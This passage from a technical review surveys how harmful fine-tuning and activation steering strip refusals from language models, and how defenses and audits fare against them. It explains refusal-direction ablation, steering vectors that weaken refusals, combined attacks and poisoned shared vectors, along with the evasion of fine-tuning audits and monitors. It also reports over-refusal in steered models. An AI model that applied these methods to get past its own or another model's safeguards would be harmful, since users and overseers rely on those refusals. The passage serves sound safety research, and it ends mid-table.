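| 1,000 examples, none harmful | 1.3% | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 examples, 10% harmful | 33.7% | 28.3% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 examples, 20% harmful | 61.7% | 55.2% | 25.5% |
| 2,500 examples, 10% harmful | 75.3% | 73.8% | 50.9% |
| Open-ended instructions, 10% harmful | 40.7% | 43.4% | 36.7% |

In the second row, Booster cut the attack success rate by three quarters, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 93 percent. The safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but later jobs took no longer than usual. But the protection weakened as the harmful data grew, and it nearly vanished when the task was following open-ended instructions, which is the closest to customizing a chatbot. Labeling film reviews is also a narrow task, so good accuracy on it is weak evidence of a model's wider abilities.

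Another reason for caution is that the harmful answers used to prepare the model, the harmful examples in the customer's data and the test requests all came from one public collection, BeaverTails. A defense can do well in such a test by adapting to that collection. Feng and colleagues used separate sets of test requests to reduce this risk.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported much less favorable results in *TamperBench*, an independent comparison. They rebuilt seven defenses of this type and applied each to three models with about 8 billion parameters. For every defended model, they searched for the most damaging training settings, excluding any that lowered its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, by more than a tenth. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully they complied and how specific and convincing they were.

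No defense withstood the full set of attacks. On two of the models, the average harmfulness score with Booster was within 0.04 of the score without a defense. Targeted Vaccine did worse. Two Llama models lost most of their general ability, with MMLU-Pro scores falling from around 0.4 to below 0.1, and attacks still raised their harmfulness to at least 0.70. Hossain and colleagues also cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers often report resistance to thousands of steps of harmful training, but the best result under outside testing was several hundred steps.

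These results apply most directly to open-weight models, because the attackers in *TamperBench* had the weights and could train as they liked. A hosted service can limit training length and remove much of the harmful data first. Hossain and colleagues also tried a weaker attack, with a short training run and 2 percent harmful data, after tuning Booster's settings for each model. Booster then reduced the harmfulness score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on the base version of Llama-3-8B. Preparation therefore seems most useful when combined with screening, which weakens attacks. Even so, the tuned version of Booster lowered Llama-3-8B-Instruct's MMLU-Pro score by 0.08, from about 0.45, and every customer would get that weaker model.

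### Limiting what training can change

The simplest protection during training is to mix refusals into the customer's data. In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) added between 100 and 2,000 harmful requests with safe responses, mostly refusals, to 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca. They trained LoRA adapters for three base models on these mixtures. Without the safety examples, 44 of LLaMA 7B's first 50 answers to malicious instructions were unsafe. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and Bianchi and colleagues conclude that a few hundred, or about 3 percent of the data, can improve safety substantially.

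Adding safety examples barely hurt performance on standard benchmarks. On a reading comprehension test, for instance, LLaMA 7B scored 77.2 percent without safety examples and 77.1 percent with 2,000. But when the researchers asked 50 harmless questions that resembled dangerous ones, such as where to shoot a photo, the model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them as if they were unsafe. A provider that tests only harmful requests and general ability would miss this problem.

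The wording of the safety examples also mattered. Models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I...?") complied more often with harmful commands ("Write a guide to...") than models trained to refuse such commands. A provider's safety examples therefore need to cover different forms of request as well as different subjects.

Bianchi and colleagues started from models with no safety training, so they showed that a few examples can create refusals, not that they can preserve existing ones. Qi and colleagues worked on preservation in their 2024 study of the first few tokens. Their method replaces the usual penalty for each token of a training answer with

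(2/β*ₜ*) log(1 + exp(β*ₜ*Δ*ₜ*))

where Δ*ₜ* is the logarithm of the token's probability under the original model minus its logarithm under the model in training. Before training the two models are identical, so Δ*ₜ* is zero. It becomes negative as training makes the token more probable. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, each token's influence on the weights is multiplied by

2 / (1 + exp(−β*ₜ*Δ*ₜ*))

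This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the token becomes more probable. The constant βₜ controls how quickly it shrinks, and Qi and colleagues made it large for the first five tokens and small for the rest. If training has made a token 7.4 times as probable as it was, the value they used for the second to fifth tokens cuts its influence to about 4 percent of normal, while the value for later tokens leaves it at about 90 percent.

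This limit kept Llama-2's attack success rate below 5 percent even after harmful fine-tuning. The researchers also fine-tuned models on harmless tasks to measure how much the limit reduced performance. On database queries it made almost no difference, with scores of 98.5 with the limit and 99.1 without it. On grade-school mathematics, ordinary fine-tuning raised Llama-2's accuracy from 25.5 to 41.7 percent, while limited fine-tuning raised it to 37.4 percent, about a quarter less improvement. The limit had little harm to prevent in that case, because ordinary fine-tuning on the mathematics problems raised the attack success rate only to 3.3 percent. Google's Gemma lost no accuracy on the same task. A provider would do better to apply the limit where tests show it is needed than to apply it at full strength to every job.

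*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) chooses which tokens to protect based on their content. It compares a safety-trained model with its base version on harmful questions, finds the 50 tokens whose probabilities differ most, and constrains those during fine-tuning. This makes sense if safety training depends on certain words and not only on where they appear in an answer's opening.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, limit the change to the weights themselves. Their method lets training finish and then edits the adapter, without any extra data or training. For each layer they subtract the base model's weights from the safety-trained model's:

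*V* = *W*(safety-trained) − *W*(base)

The matrix *V* records what the developer's training after pretraining changed, including both safety and general skill at following instructions. From it they compute

*C* = *VV*ᵀ / ‖*V*‖

where ‖*V*‖ measures the overall size of *V*. They then multiply the adapter's update, *BA*, by *C*. This emphasizes the parts of the update that lie along directions the developer's training changed a lot and shrinks the other parts. The method compares *CBA* with *BA* and substitutes the edited version only in layers where their similarity falls below a threshold. In the other layers the customer's adapter stays as it was.

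In the main test, Hsu and colleagues imitated a customer with a real task and some harmful data by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples. They scored the model's summaries by their word overlap with summaries written by people. For comparison, they tried adding ten safety examples, following Bianchi and colleagues' approach.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Attack success rate | Summary score |
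|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.0% | 34.0% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 45.5% | 50.7% |
| LoRA with ten safety examples | 10.3% | 50.2% |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8% | 49.8% |

Safe LoRA kept almost all of the improvement in summaries and removed most of the added risk, but using ten safety examples worked nearly as well. In the same test on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the ten examples did slightly better, with an attack success rate of 8.5 percent versus 10.3 percent for Safe LoRA. Safe LoRA also had to edit about 35 percent of the layers on that model, up from 11 percent on Llama-2, a difference Hsu and colleagues attribute to Llama-3's weaker safety training.

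Safe LoRA clearly beat safety examples only when Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2 on about 50,000 ordinary Alpaca examples. The attack success rate was 86.7 percent with ordinary LoRA, 80.0 percent with safety examples and 6.7 percent with Safe LoRA. But Hsu and colleagues had again added only ten safety examples, while Bianchi and colleagues' 3 percent would have meant about 1,500. The result shows that the number of safety examples has to grow with the dataset, not that the approach is weak, as Hsu and colleagues suggest. The 86.7 percent also overstates the danger, because they counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a successful attack. Those answers averaged 2.25 on a 1-to-5 harmfulness scale.

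When the customer's data were entirely harmful, Hsu and colleagues edited every layer. The attack success rate returned to its original 3.0 percent, and the model's conversation score returned to within 0.03 points of the original. This suggests the edit had undone nearly everything the model learned from fine-tuning. That is a good outcome when the customer is malicious, but an honest customer whose model was edited this way would have paid for a training job and received something close to the original model.

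### Repairing the finished model

If training has already weakened a model's refusals, the provider can try to restore them afterwards. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, do this by pruning, which means setting selected weights to zero. They run harmful requests and answers through the fine-tuned model and score each weight *wⱼ* by

average of |*wⱼ*| × ‖*Xⱼ*‖

where *Xⱼ* is the input that the weight multiplies and the average runs over the harmful examples. A weight scores highly if it is large and receives strong inputs when the model processes harmful text. The method deletes a fixed share of the weights with the highest scores and needs no further training.

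Huang and colleagues tested it on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning on 5,000 examples of the film review task, with the harmful share ranging from zero to one half. On average, pruning reduced the attack success rate from 73.5 to 60.9 percent and accuracy on the reviews from 95.0 to 93.1 percent. That gain in safety is too small for a service to rely on, but it was steadier than that of most other defenses in the test. The attack success rate stayed between 61 and 65 percent for every mixture that contained harmful data. When none of the customer's data were harmful, pruning didn't help, and the rate was 52.9 percent with it and 52.3 percent without it. One likely reason the gain was modest is that the score measures how much a weight matters for harmful answers but not whether it matters just as much for harmless ones.

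*Antidote* is more useful as evidence about the earlier defenses. In its tests with 10 percent harmful data, the attack success rate was 80.0 percent with Vaccine and 79.0 percent without it. In the Booster experiments, Vaccine had reduced the rate from 33.7 to 28.3 percent. Both papers used Llama-2-7B and the same review task, but the *Antidote* tests used more data and trained more intensively. Huang and colleagues found that more intensive training also broke two defenses that act during fine-tuning. They report that some tasks need such training for good accuracy, so a provider that capped the intensity would leave some customers with worse models.

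A short round of safety training looks more promising than pruning for restoring refusals lost by accident. Guo and colleagues restored refusals with 10 to 50 safety examples after fine-tuning on ordinary data. A provider could add such a round to every job at little expense, and the customer could not remove it without submitting another job. The provider would also have to check for false refusals, because Bianchi and colleagues' model began refusing safe requests when it was trained on too many safety examples.

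### Testing the copy before release

*Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* (Davies, Winsor and colleagues, 2025) concludes that checking training samples one at a time cannot be a complete defense, because data that look harmless can still introduce harmful behavior. A provider therefore also needs to check the dataset as a whole or the fine-tuned model.

Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, did both. They used an AI agent that could read the training data, query the model from before and after fine-tuning, and run tests on it. The agent chose what to examine and then gave a risk score from 0 to 10. The researchers tried it on eight malicious fine-tuning jobs, all of which had passed ordinary content moderation, and five harmless ones, with 20 audits of each. The table shows how often the agent identified the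 malicious jobs when the score threshold was set to allow 1 percent false alarms.

| What the agent could use | Malicious jobs detected |
|---|---|
| Its own questions to both models | 1.4% |
| A standard test of 330 harmful requests | 19.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% |
| Data, questions and standard test | 35.6% |
| All tools, including tests it adapted to the data | 56.2% |

A standard safety test alone missed four fifths of the malicious jobs, even though the models those jobs produced all gave harmful answers under the right conditions. Reading the data helped the agent work out what to test for. With all its tools, the agent caught each of the eight jobs in at least some of its audits.

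The 56.2 percent detection rate is fragile, however. It allows a false alarm rate of 1 percent, which is one mistaken audit out of 100 (20 for each of five harmless jobs). With a threshold strict enough to avoid that mistake too, detection with all tools fell to 6.2 percent. Combining several audits gave steadier results. When ten agents that could only use the data and question the models reported to another agent that made the final decision, detection was 49.4 percent with no false alarms. A single agent with the same tools reached 5.6 percent. With the combined method, the provider would have to pay for at least eleven audits instead of one.

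Some of the high scores for harmless jobs were also reasonable. One of these jobs taught the model a language with little training data, and afterwards the model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, although its answers weren't very useful. An audit can therefore also reveal accidental loss of refusals, in which case the right response is to repair the copy rather than punish the customer.

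Malicious customers are rare, which causes the same problem here as in screening. If 10 of every 10,000 jobs are malicious, an agent with these error rates would catch five or six of them and falsely flag about 100 honest customers. That is tolerable if a flag leads to a second look, but not if it leads to a ban. A more capable agent might do better, since Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and got weaker results from the two other models they tried.

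### Monitoring the copy in use

Once the fine-tuned copy is in service, the provider can run a separate classifier on the requests and answers. Fine-tuning the copy doesn't change the classifier, so this protection works even if the copy no longer refuses anything. It also covers third-party exploitation, where neither the customer nor the data looked suspicious. Egler and colleagues list such moderation among the checks already in use, along with data filters and tests of the finished model, but they didn't measure how much it would add to their audits.

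The classifier uses computing power on every request and may delay the answer. The provider also has to process conversations that a hospital or law firm may want to keep private. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a copy that receives 100,000 harmless requests a day would wrongly block 1,000 of them.

Counting flags is more informative here than it was for training data, because misuse can make up a much larger share of the traffic than harmful examples did of the data. Suppose a copy receives 1,000 requests a day and the classifier has the same error rates as the filter in the screening example. The classifier would raise about 10 flags if all the requests were harmless, and about 99 in total if 100 of them were harmful. The provider could then investigate the copy and withdraw it. This works against sustained misuse, but not against someone who needs only one dangerous answer and gets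 it past the classifier on the first attempt.

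## Does steering a model's activations weaken its refusals?

Like fine-tuning, activation steering can weaken a model's refusals, even when the steering vector is unrelated to safety. People often describe steering as a more precise, and perhaps safer, way to customize a model than fine-tuning because it leaves the model's weights unchanged.

### How a steering vector works

At each layer of a language model, every token has an activation *h*, a list of several thousand numbers. Steering replaces it with

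*h*′ = *h* + *mv*

where *v* is the steering vector and the multiplier *m* sets the strength. A positive *m* strengthens the behavior and a negative one weakens it, so the same vector can serve opposite purposes. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026), which builds vectors to make models safer, warns that applying one with the opposite sign may increase unsafe behavior.

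Developers usually find *v* by comparing examples. Suppose a company wants to control how much its chatbot flatters people. It collects *N* questions, each with one flattering answer (*a*⁺) and one frank answer (*a*⁻), runs the model on both versions and averages the differences in activations at one layer:

*v* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ [*h*(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁺) − *h*(*qᵢ*, *aᵢ*⁻)]

What the two versions share, such as the topic, largely cancels out, leaving whatever consistently differs between them, including differences the company didn't intend. If the flattering answers also tend to give users whatever they want, the vector will include some of that compliance.

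### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied the same method to refusal itself. They averaged a model's activations over harmful requests and subtracted the average over harmless ones:

*r* = mean *h*(harmful) − mean *h*(harmless)

They did this for 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Different layers and token positions give different candidates for *r*, and they kept the one that best controlled refusals while changing little else.

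The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. When the researchers removed the part of each activation that lay along *r*, the models began to answer those requests. Adding *r* made them refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that the information could be dangerous.

The effect of removing the direction depended on the model and its instructions. On a second set of harmful requests, removal raised the attack success rate against Qwen 7B from 7.0 to 79.2 percent, and the developer's standing instructions made little difference. Against Llama-2-7B, the rate rose from zero to only 22.6 percent with those instructions, but to 79.9 percent without them.

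The experiments show that one direction is enough to control most refusals, but they don't rule out others. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found several more directions that hardly affect one another. Intervening on each of them weakened refusals more than intervening on random vectors did, although directions found later in the search had less effect.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behavior, such as declining a harmful request or a question that lacks essential information. The cosine similarity between directions, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones, was typically 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. Adding any of them made the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and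 the choice of direction mainly affected how it phrased the refusal. Removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds, but the model still declined roughly 30 to 50 percent of requests that were incomplete or beyond its abilities. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) also found separate directions for refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety, with effects that varied greatly between model families.

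Recognizing harm and refusing may also be separate. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, describes earlier work by Zhao and colleagues in which a model could still represent a request as harmful after an attack suppressed the refusal. Guo and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about fine-tuned models.

Xiong and colleagues suggest thinking of refusal as a threshold. The model computes a score for how harmful a request looks and refuses if the score is high enough. If the score is the dot product *r* · *h*, steering changes it to

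*r* · *h* + *m*(*r* · *v*)

Suppose a model refuses any request that scores above 2. A plainly harmful request scores 3, and a disguised one scores 2.3. A steering vector that lowers every score by 0.5 brings the plain request down to 2.5, which the model still refuses, and the disguised one down to 1.8, which it answers. Real refusals are more complicated, but the example shows how a steered model can pass an ordinary safety test and still be easier to attack.

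### Vectors for traits unrelated to refusal

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski and colleagues, March 2026) audited six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers steered each model toward or away from nine traits, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), openness and willingness to coordinate with other AIs. None of the steering vectors was meant to affect refusals. The researchers then sent the models 100 harmful requests in three forms: as written, with a demand that the answer open in a certain way, and with a ban on the usual wording of refusals.

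Steering raised the attack success rate by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50, depending on the trait. The average changes across all traits and strengths were much smaller. The last column of the table covers the test with a dictated opening. It shows how much of the variation among the nine vectors is explained by their overlap with the refusal direction.

| Model | Average change, plain requests | Average change, dictated opening | Average change, banned wording | Variation explained |
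|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 3.7 points | 1.4 points | 3.3 points | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.9 | 13.5 | 8.2 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 3.3 | 20.6 | 15.6 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 2.2 | 12.7 | 17.9 | 88% |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 87% |
| Gemma 7B | 4.2 | 5.6 | 4.3 | 87% |

The paper is inconsistent about what steering does without an attack. Its opening diagram shows steering alone raising the attack success rate of Qwen2.5 14B from 4 to 42 percent. But Li and colleagues write that such changes are typically below 15 points, and the average change for that model was 3.3 points. In their worked example, the same model kept refusing a plain harmful request after they steered it toward sycophancy. The 38-point rise is therefore an extreme case at best, and the averages are a better guide. The averages fit the threshold explanation, since steering alone usually did little but greatly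 changed the success of simple attacks in the three larger Qwen models.

The effects were hard to predict from the traits' names. Steering toward sycophancy or openness generally weakened refusals, as one might expect, but steering toward coordination with other AIs strengthened them. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also strengthened refusals, and it made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. Its lower attack success rate doesn't make it a good vector to use.

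Overlap with the refusal direction predicted the effects much better. Vectors that pointed partly against it weakened refusals, and vectors that pointed partly along it strengthened them. The fit was strong in five of the six models, though each calculation used only nine vectors. The exception was Qwen2.5 3B, but steering barely changed its attack success rate in that test, so there was little variation to explain. In the other two tests, overlap explained 66 and 88 percent of the variation in that model's attack success rate.

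Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to steering. Their evidence is that, in the attacks, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen changed far less than the larger Qwen models. But with plain requests the largest Qwen changed least, and with a dictated opening the 14-billion model changed more than the 32-billion one.

They also argue that steering left general ability almost intact, so the models weren't simply malfunctioning. That holds for the larger Qwen models, but one vector changed the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's MMLU score by 12 points. Gemma scored 22 percent before any steering, which is below chance, so the test can't show whether steering damaged it.

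### Random vectors and labeled features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *The Rogue Scalpel* that random vectors also weaken refusals. This suggests that overlap with the refusal direction isn't the whole explanation, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular, with a typical cosine similarity of about 0.016, positive or negative.

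The tests used the same 100 harmful requests as Li and colleagues, on models that complied with none of them without steering. Steering with random vectors raised the rate of harmful compliance to between 1 and 13 percent, depending on the model and the request. An earlier version of the paper gave a range of 2 to 27 percent. In the main test, with 1,000 random vectors per model, the average rate was 4.6 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.8 percent for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama complied most often with requests about fraud, at 13 percent, and almost never with requests for sexual content.

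These vectors were large compared with the activations, so the experiment doesn't show that a slight disturbance is enough to weaken refusals. The steered models could still answer coherently, though. The researchers counted incoherent answers as safe, and Llama's MMLU score fell by less than one point. People checked 100 answers that the automated judge had labeled harmful and agreed with the label on 94.

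Korznikov and colleagues also tested 1,000 labeled features from a sparse autoencoder. The labels did not indicate which features would weaken refusals. The most harmful feature, which made Llama comply with 35 of the 100 requests, represented modal verbs such as "might". Steering with a feature for Portuguese made the model answer in Portuguese, as intended, but also made it comply with a request it normally refused.

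In all, 817 of the 1,000 features led to at least one harmful answer, but with 100 requests and an average success rate of 4.6 percent, most vectors should succeed at least once by chance. The number of features that succeeded on five or more requests is more useful, but Korznikov and colleagues give it as 353 in one place and 668 in another. The lower figure seems more plausible, because 387 of the random vectors also succeeded on five or more, with the same average rate. The paper also describes features as 1 to 4 points more harmful than random vectors, but this comes from a test with a single request. Over all 100 requests, both averaged 4.6 percent.

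A feature that made a model comply with one kind of harmful request was not much more likely than other features to do so with another kind. A provider therefore can't identify the dangerous features with a short list of test requests. The researchers also found the problem in a public steering service. With the default settings, steering with a feature labeled "brand identity" led Llama to comply with several harmful requests, often after a disclaimer or under the pretense of writing fiction. These examples were selected, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens. The researchers also showed that an attacker can combine weak effects into a stronger one, which raised harmful compliance about fourfold on average.

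The 30 most harmful features had an average cosine similarity of 0.027 with the refusal direction, which is close to zero and, if anything, on the side of more refusal. Korznikov and colleagues therefore reject overlap as the main explanation. Their results and those of Li and colleagues seem to conflict but can both be right, because the two groups used different kinds of vector. Li and colleagues built theirs from contrasting answers, which can easily pick up a difference in willingness to comply. Random vectors and SAE features have no such source of overlap, so their effects probably come from other refusal directions or from disturbances that grow in later layers. Even for Li and colleagues' trait vectors, overlap is only a partial explanation, since removing the overlapping part eliminated less than half of their effect.

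### What outside attackers can gain

Steering is a more realistic danger when third parties exploit it. Xiong and colleagues tested this case with two vectors that a developer might well want. One made the model more compliant, and they built it from harmless instructions paired with the beginning of either a refusal or a helpful answer. The other made the model write in JSON, a format that other software can read, and they built it from requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

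Both vectors worked as intended. With the compliance vector, Gemma-7B refused 1 percent of harmless requests instead of 18 percent. With the JSON vector, it produced valid JSON 81 percent of the time instead of 69 percent. The table compares the benefit with the loss of safety for the two Llama models. The harmful requests were either plain or rewritten by an automated attacker.

| Model and vector | Benefit | Harmful requests | Attack success rate |
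|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 2% → 0% | Plain | 2% → 38.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | Plain | 0% → 11.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, JSON | Valid JSON: 61% → 74% | Rewritten | 77% → 88.8% |
| Llama-2-7B, compliance | Harmless requests refused: 9% → 6% | Rewritten | 77% → 95% |

The steering in the first row did much more harm than good. Llama-3-8B already refused almost no harmless requests, so the developer gained only two percentage points of helpfulness and lost more than 36 points of safety. The JSON result is more surprising, because a preference for one file format has no obvious connection with harm.

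Two other automated attacks also worked better against the steered Llama-2. The compliance vector raised one attack's success rate from 10 to 20 percent and the other's from 20 to 34 percent. The JSON vector raised them to 14 and 26 percent. Each test used only 50 requests, so the increase from 10 to 14 percent represents two more successes.

Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most for the first few tokens of the answer, which fits the idea that refusals depend mainly on how an answer begins. A model that answers in JSON, for example, starts with a curly bracket rather than the apology that usually begins a refusal. They also plotted the model's activations on a two-dimensional map, where steering moved about 60 percent of harmful requests into the region of harmless ones. Such maps distort distances, so this result is more an illustration than a measurement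 of the effect. They sensibly advise developers to test the steered model as well as the original, and to test it again whenever the vector or its strength changes.

### Steering against over-refusal

Some developers steer models specifically to reduce false refusals. An ideal vector would make a model explain how to build a prop knife for a play without making it more willing to explain how to build a bomb. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé tested five steering methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They chose the steering strength to balance helpfulness against safety. In the versions reported here, they also designed the vectors to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

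The table gives their results for vectors built from mean differences. The safety score is 100 percent minus a classifier's harmfulness score. For the last column, the researchers combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known attack prompts.

| Model | Alarming but harmless requests answered | Safety score, plain harmful requests | Safety score, disguised harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
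| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

Safety against disguised requests, shown in the last column, fell by 5 to 30 points for every combination of model and method. A developer who looked only at the first two columns would miss this drop and probably release most of these models. The researchers attribute the drop to disguised requests producing activations close to those of harmless ones. A vector that encourages the model to answer harmless-looking requests therefore encourages it to answer disguised ones too.

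*AOR-Bench* (2026) found the same trade-off in audio language models, where steering reduced false refusals somewhat but could also reduce justified ones.

Steering a model toward refusal can make it more resistant to attacks but less useful. In *OPIUM* (2026), adding a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B reduced the attack success rate from 32.5 to 14.1 percent, but it also reduced the share of harmless requests answered in full from 56.3 to 38.4 percent. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) made a model more resistant to attacks by turning up a refusal feature, but this lowered its general performance. Turning up a feature for philosophy also lowered performance, so at least part of the damage came from steering itself rather than from the extra caution.

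### Harmful training carried over by a vector

In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a steering vector could reproduce the broad misbehavior that sometimes follows narrow fine-tuning. They fine-tuned models to write insecure code, measured how this changed the activations, then amplified the average change and added it to the original model's activations. The table shows the share of harmful requests that received a coherent, harmful answer.

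| Model | Original | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Original plus steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Cao and colleagues conclude that steering is generally more dangerous than the fine-tuning it imitates. The comparison isn't quite fair, because they amplified the change they copied from fine-tuning. When they added it to Qwen3.5-27B at its natural size, only 0.3 percent of the answers were harmful. The rate peaked at 37.4 percent at a moderate strength. It fell to zero at the highest, but only 4 of the 313 answers at that strength were coherent, so the zero doesn't mean the model had become safe again.

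The term "emergent misalignment" fits this result only loosely. It originally described misbehavior in answers to ordinary questions, whereas Cao and colleagues measured compliance with harmful requests, so their finding is closer to a loss of refusals. A narrow source still produced a broad effect, since the requests had nothing to do with code. Vectors from training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also raised the rate of harmful answers, but vectors from training on secure code had no comparable effect.

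The results for Llama and Gemma should worry anyone who runs a steering service, because a vector taken from fine-tuning on insecure code considerably weakened the original models' refusals. The fine-tuning itself hardly changed how the models answered the harmful requests. Checking the model's weights would not reveal the problem, because steering doesn't change them. A vector from a stranger may also be harmful by design. *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface* (2026) found that a shared vector can keep its advertised effect on harmless prompts while weakening refusals.

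### From small open models to frontier systems

All of these experiments used open-weight models, because researchers need access to activations. Most of the models had fewer than 35 billion parameters, and several date from 2023 or 2024. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current frontier model would fail.

Size alone probably doesn't protect a model from steering. Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in models with up to 72 billion parameters. When Korznikov and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-70B with random vectors, at a strength chosen to weaken refusals, it complied with about a quarter of the harmful requests. Their combined attack raised that to 50.4 percent, but on Qwen2.5-32B the same attack did worse than random vectors. Differences between model families seem to matter at least as much as size.

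Newer training methods could affect how well steering works even more. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer, so they can reconsider a request after steering has affected the first few tokens. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that this reasoning disrupts simple steering of refusals, though only in a small model with 8 billion parameters. Models trained to give safe partial answers may also depend less on a single choice between refusing and complying, but none of the studies above tested one.

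Users of a closed model can steer its activations only if the provider offers steering as a feature, and the provider can then limit the steering strength and monitor the answers. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can steer it at any strength, without a provider monitoring the answers.

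## Can activation steering be made safe for users?

If part of a steering vector weakens refusals, a developer can try to remove that part and keep the rest. Researchers have tried removing the part that lies along the known refusal direction, and have also tried this with a direction found by training.

### Subtracting the refusal direction

Li and colleagues corrected the vectors in their audit by subtracting whatever lay along the refusal direction. If *r* is that direction, scaled to length 1, the corrected vector is

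*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *r*)*r*

In a toy model whose activations have only two numbers, suppose the steering vector is *v* = (3, −4) and the refusal direction is *r* = (0, 1). Their dot product is −4, so *v* pushes against refusal. Subtracting −4 × (0, 1) from *v* leaves (3, 0), which has no component along *r*. The 3, which might make answers more concise, is unchanged. This operation, called projection, needs no training and takes almost no computing time.

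Projection modestly reduced the effect of steering on attack success. Li and colleagues averaged the size of the change in attack success rate over all their traits and steering strengths. Projection reduced this average by about 15 to 25 percent in the five models with at least 7 billion parameters, and by 11 percent in the smallest model. For Qwen2.5 14B, for example, the average fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points when attackers dictated the opening of the answer. The average counts decreases in attack success as well as increases, so part of the reduction came from vectors that had made the model safer.

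The vectors' overlap with the refusal direction had predicted their effects well in those five models, but it may not be the whole cause of the harm. Li and colleagues suggest that the corrected vectors may still push against other refusal directions, and that later layers may recreate some of the effect that projection removed.

### Learning which direction to remove

In *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, Li and Kasneci (2026), two of the same researchers, find the direction through training. Their method, Constrained Ablation for Safe Steering, keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only a direction *u* of length 1. It subtracts the component of *v* along *u* and rescales the result to the original length of *v*. Three terms determine which *u* is best.

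The safety term compares the unsteered model with the model under the corrected vector on harmful requests, some of them disguised. It looks only at words typical of refusals, such as "cannot" and "sorry", in the first four tokens of the answer:

Σ *p*(word) × log [*p*(word) / *q*(word)]

Here *p* is the probability in the unsteered model and *q* is the probability in the steered one. The sum rises when steering makes refusal words less likely and can fall below zero when steering makes them more likely.

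The effect term compares the probabilities of all possible tokens under the corrected and original vectors, using prompts that bring out the intended trait, and grows as those probabilities differ more. The false-refusal term uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous and grows when the corrected vector makes refusal words more likely than they are in the unsteered model.

Training tries to make the safety term as low as possible while keeping the other two within limits, ε. It does so by minimizing

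*L*(safety) + λ₁[*L*(effect) − ε₁] + λ₂[*L*(false refusal) − ε₂]

After each update to *u*, the software raises λ₁ if the effect term exceeds its limit and lowers it otherwise, but never below zero. It adjusts λ₂ the same way. The penalty for exceeding a limit therefore grows until training brings the term back within it. The procedure doesn't guarantee that *u* will be the best possible direction or that the final vector will meet both limits exactly.

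Unlike projection, the learned direction can make a steering vector push toward refusal. In the toy example, suppose training settles on *u* = (0.28, −0.96), which is close to the refusal axis but slightly tilted. Removing it from (3, −4) leaves about (1.69, 0.49), and restoring the original length gives (4.8, 1.4), which points toward refusal. A corrected vector can therefore make a model more cautious than it was before any steering, and the safety term rewards this.

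Li and Kasneci tested vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. They used plain harmful requests and six kinds of attack, three of which they had kept out of training. The table gives the average attack success rate, with the worst combination of trait and attack in brackets.

| Model | Unsteered | Steered | After projection | After learned correction |
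|---|---|---|---|---|
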